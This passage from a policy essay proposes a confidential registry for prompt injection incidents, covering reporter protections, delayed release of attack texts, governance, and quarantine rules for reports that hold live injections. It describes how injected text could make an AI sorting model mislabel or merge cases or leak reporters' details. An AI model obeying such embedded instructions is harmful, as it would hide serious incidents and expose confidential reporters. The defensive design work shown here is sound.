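The best-known model for confidential reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975 and has received more than two million reports. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish the people who sent them. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections and to the industry's early involvement in its design.

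Reporting prompt injection warrants similar protection. An administrator may fear blame for connecting the assistant to the payroll folder, and her employer may fear claims from staff. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

The argument for public intake is that outsiders can check reports and warn other users immediately. Confidentiality can also protect a vendor more than a victim, because a company might report every embarrassing case to the registry without telling its customers.

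Protection alone isn't enough. NASA also runs a version of the aviation system for American railways, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and labour unions, which help run other aviation reporting programmes, hardly exist. Their study also excludes security incidents, in which an attacker may benefit from what a registry publishes.

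The best compromise is confidential intake with a public record of each case. The registry would know who Maria is, because fully anonymous reports are hard to follow up and easy to fake, but it would not publish her name or her employer's. It would name the product once a case reached grade 3. That grade doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation, so a vendor couldn't keep its product's name out of the record by withholding a log. Reporting confidentially would not excuse anyone from a legal duty to notify a regulator or the people affected.

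Confidentiality makes the investigation harder. The vendor can't find Monday's log without knowing whose account to search, and identifying the account would probably reveal who reported the case. The registry should ask Maria before telling the vendor which account it was. If she refused, her case would probably stay at grade 3.

### Publishing injected text or withholding it

Publishing the attack text lets other vendors test their products and researchers check the claim. Withholding it may also achieve little, because so many attacks are already public. Damianakis and Psounis combined twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions that anyone can download.

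Most of those instructions are probably of little use to an attacker. In two competitions that supplied part of the collection, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. A text that has just worked on a shipped product is much more useful because somebody has already tested it. It may also contain the victim's name or a private address.

Publishing an incident report can also create a new injection attempt, because any public page with live injected text counts as one under the definition used here. Unit 42 disabled the links in its article on injected web pages and added a notice telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not follow them. The notice is sensible, but it works only if an agent obeys it and ignores the injected text on the same page.

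The registry should immediately publish a general description of the attack, the channel, the permissions involved and any setting that users can change to protect themselves. It can also name the method. Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks by how the text works on the model, for instance by imitating a trusted source or hiding its meaning from inspection. Such a label gives defenders something to look for without revealing the wording. The affected vendor would get the full text immediately, and other vendors and vetted researchers would get it after a short check.

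After 90 days, the registry would release an injection's text to any registered user unless it still worked on a current product. Some texts would remain restricted for a long time because prompt injection has no complete fix. These long restrictions are acceptable only if withholding the text never delays the public warning.

### Who should run the system

Vendors have the logs, and many people will complain to them first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A registry that relied on users to find its website would miss most cases. The report button should therefore be inside the product, and the vendor should be required to forward credible complaints. But a vendor that also graded its own cases would have a conflict of interest.

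A regulator could compel a vendor to hand over its logs, which no volunteer body can do, but that power may discourage people from admitting mistakes. Wei and Heim note that systems meant both to teach and to punish are rare because the two aims need different rules. They add that a regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that make it look ineffective.

Existing incident databases are independent and have experienced editors, but they depend on a few enthusiasts. Agarwal and Nene found in 2024 that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's entries, and that neither database they studied offered any incentive to report.

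A public body without regulatory powers is the best choice to receive the voluntary reports and complaints, grade the cases and publish the records, provided it has technical staff and secure funding. Regulators would continue to receive mandatory notices and could send the body the technical details. It should accept reports through one address and route them itself, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for spills and railway accidents. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, at least 45 reporting requirements are spread over 22 federal agencies.

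The railway example suggests that a neutral operator must also give companies a reason to take part. Wei and Heim write that companies cooperate with the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, partly to get information about the accident. A prompt injection registry could give vendors early access to new injected texts if they publish quarterly summaries and answer requests for logs. Urgent warnings would still go to every affected vendor, since withholding them would harm the vendor's customers.

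### Handling reports that contain live attacks

A report about prompt injection, unlike one about a medicine, may contain text that attacks the software handling it. If Maria asks her assistant to draft the report, the assistant will read the white paragraph again. If she forwards the email to the registry in the normal way, every AI tool that scans the registry's mailbox will read the paragraph too.

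Language models are good at sorting thousands of free-text reports, so the registry's operators will be tempted to use them. But an injection in a report could make the model mark a serious case as a duplicate, lower its priority or reveal another reporter's confidential details. Attackers have already targeted similar systems, including AI advertisement reviewers and Cline's agent for answering bug reports.

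CoSAI recommends AI for summarising evidence, but also warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in isolated environments. For a registry, that would mean the following rules:

- **Uploads.** The form tells reporters not to forward or paste injected text. They upload the original as a file, and the registry stores it in quarantine under a case number.
- **Display.** Staff see the text in a viewer with no active links, scripts or automatic image loading. Invisible characters appear as visible codes. A screenshot isn't a safe substitute, because many models can read text in images.
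- **Other fields.** Software treats the whole report as hostile, including the company's name and the file names. An attacker can put an instruction in any of them.
- **Sorting tools.** A language model that sorts reports sees one at a time and has no internet access, memory or access to other cases. It can only choose from a fixed list of labels, and ordinary software rejects any other output.
- **Decisions.** The model can't close, merge or delete a case. People check a random sample of the reports it ranks as unimportant, as well as every report that it suggests merging.
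- **Exports.** Public files leave out the injected text by default. Sidhu and colleagues rightly want reports in machine-readable form, but researchers will probably give those files to AI tools of their own.
- **Replication.** Investigators run injected text only on isolated copies with dummy files and accounts, and destroy those copies afterwards.

A fixed list of labels limits the damage, but an attacker can still make the model choose the wrong label. The registry can check for this by having the model label each report twice, once with the quarantined text and once without it. If the label changes, a person reads the report. Many labels will change without any attack, because the quarantined text is also evidence about the case, so the registry would need to measure how many extra reports its staff have to read.

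Access should depend on what each person needs:

| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Public | Case number, general description, links reached and grade; product name from grade 3 |
| Affected vendor | Full injected text and technical details; the reporter's account only with her consent |
| Other vendors and vetted researchers | Full injected text in quarantine, without personal data |
| Registry investigators | Everything needed for their assigned cases, including session logs |

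The registry should record each time someone opens a quarantined text or a session log. The logs may need stricter protection than the attack text. The white paragraph in Maria's email could be harmless once the vendor has fixed the assistant, but Monday's log may still contain the firm's mail and the salaries of all 20 employees. Investigators should remove such private details before sharing a log and delete the original log when the case closes, unless a court or regulator needs it.
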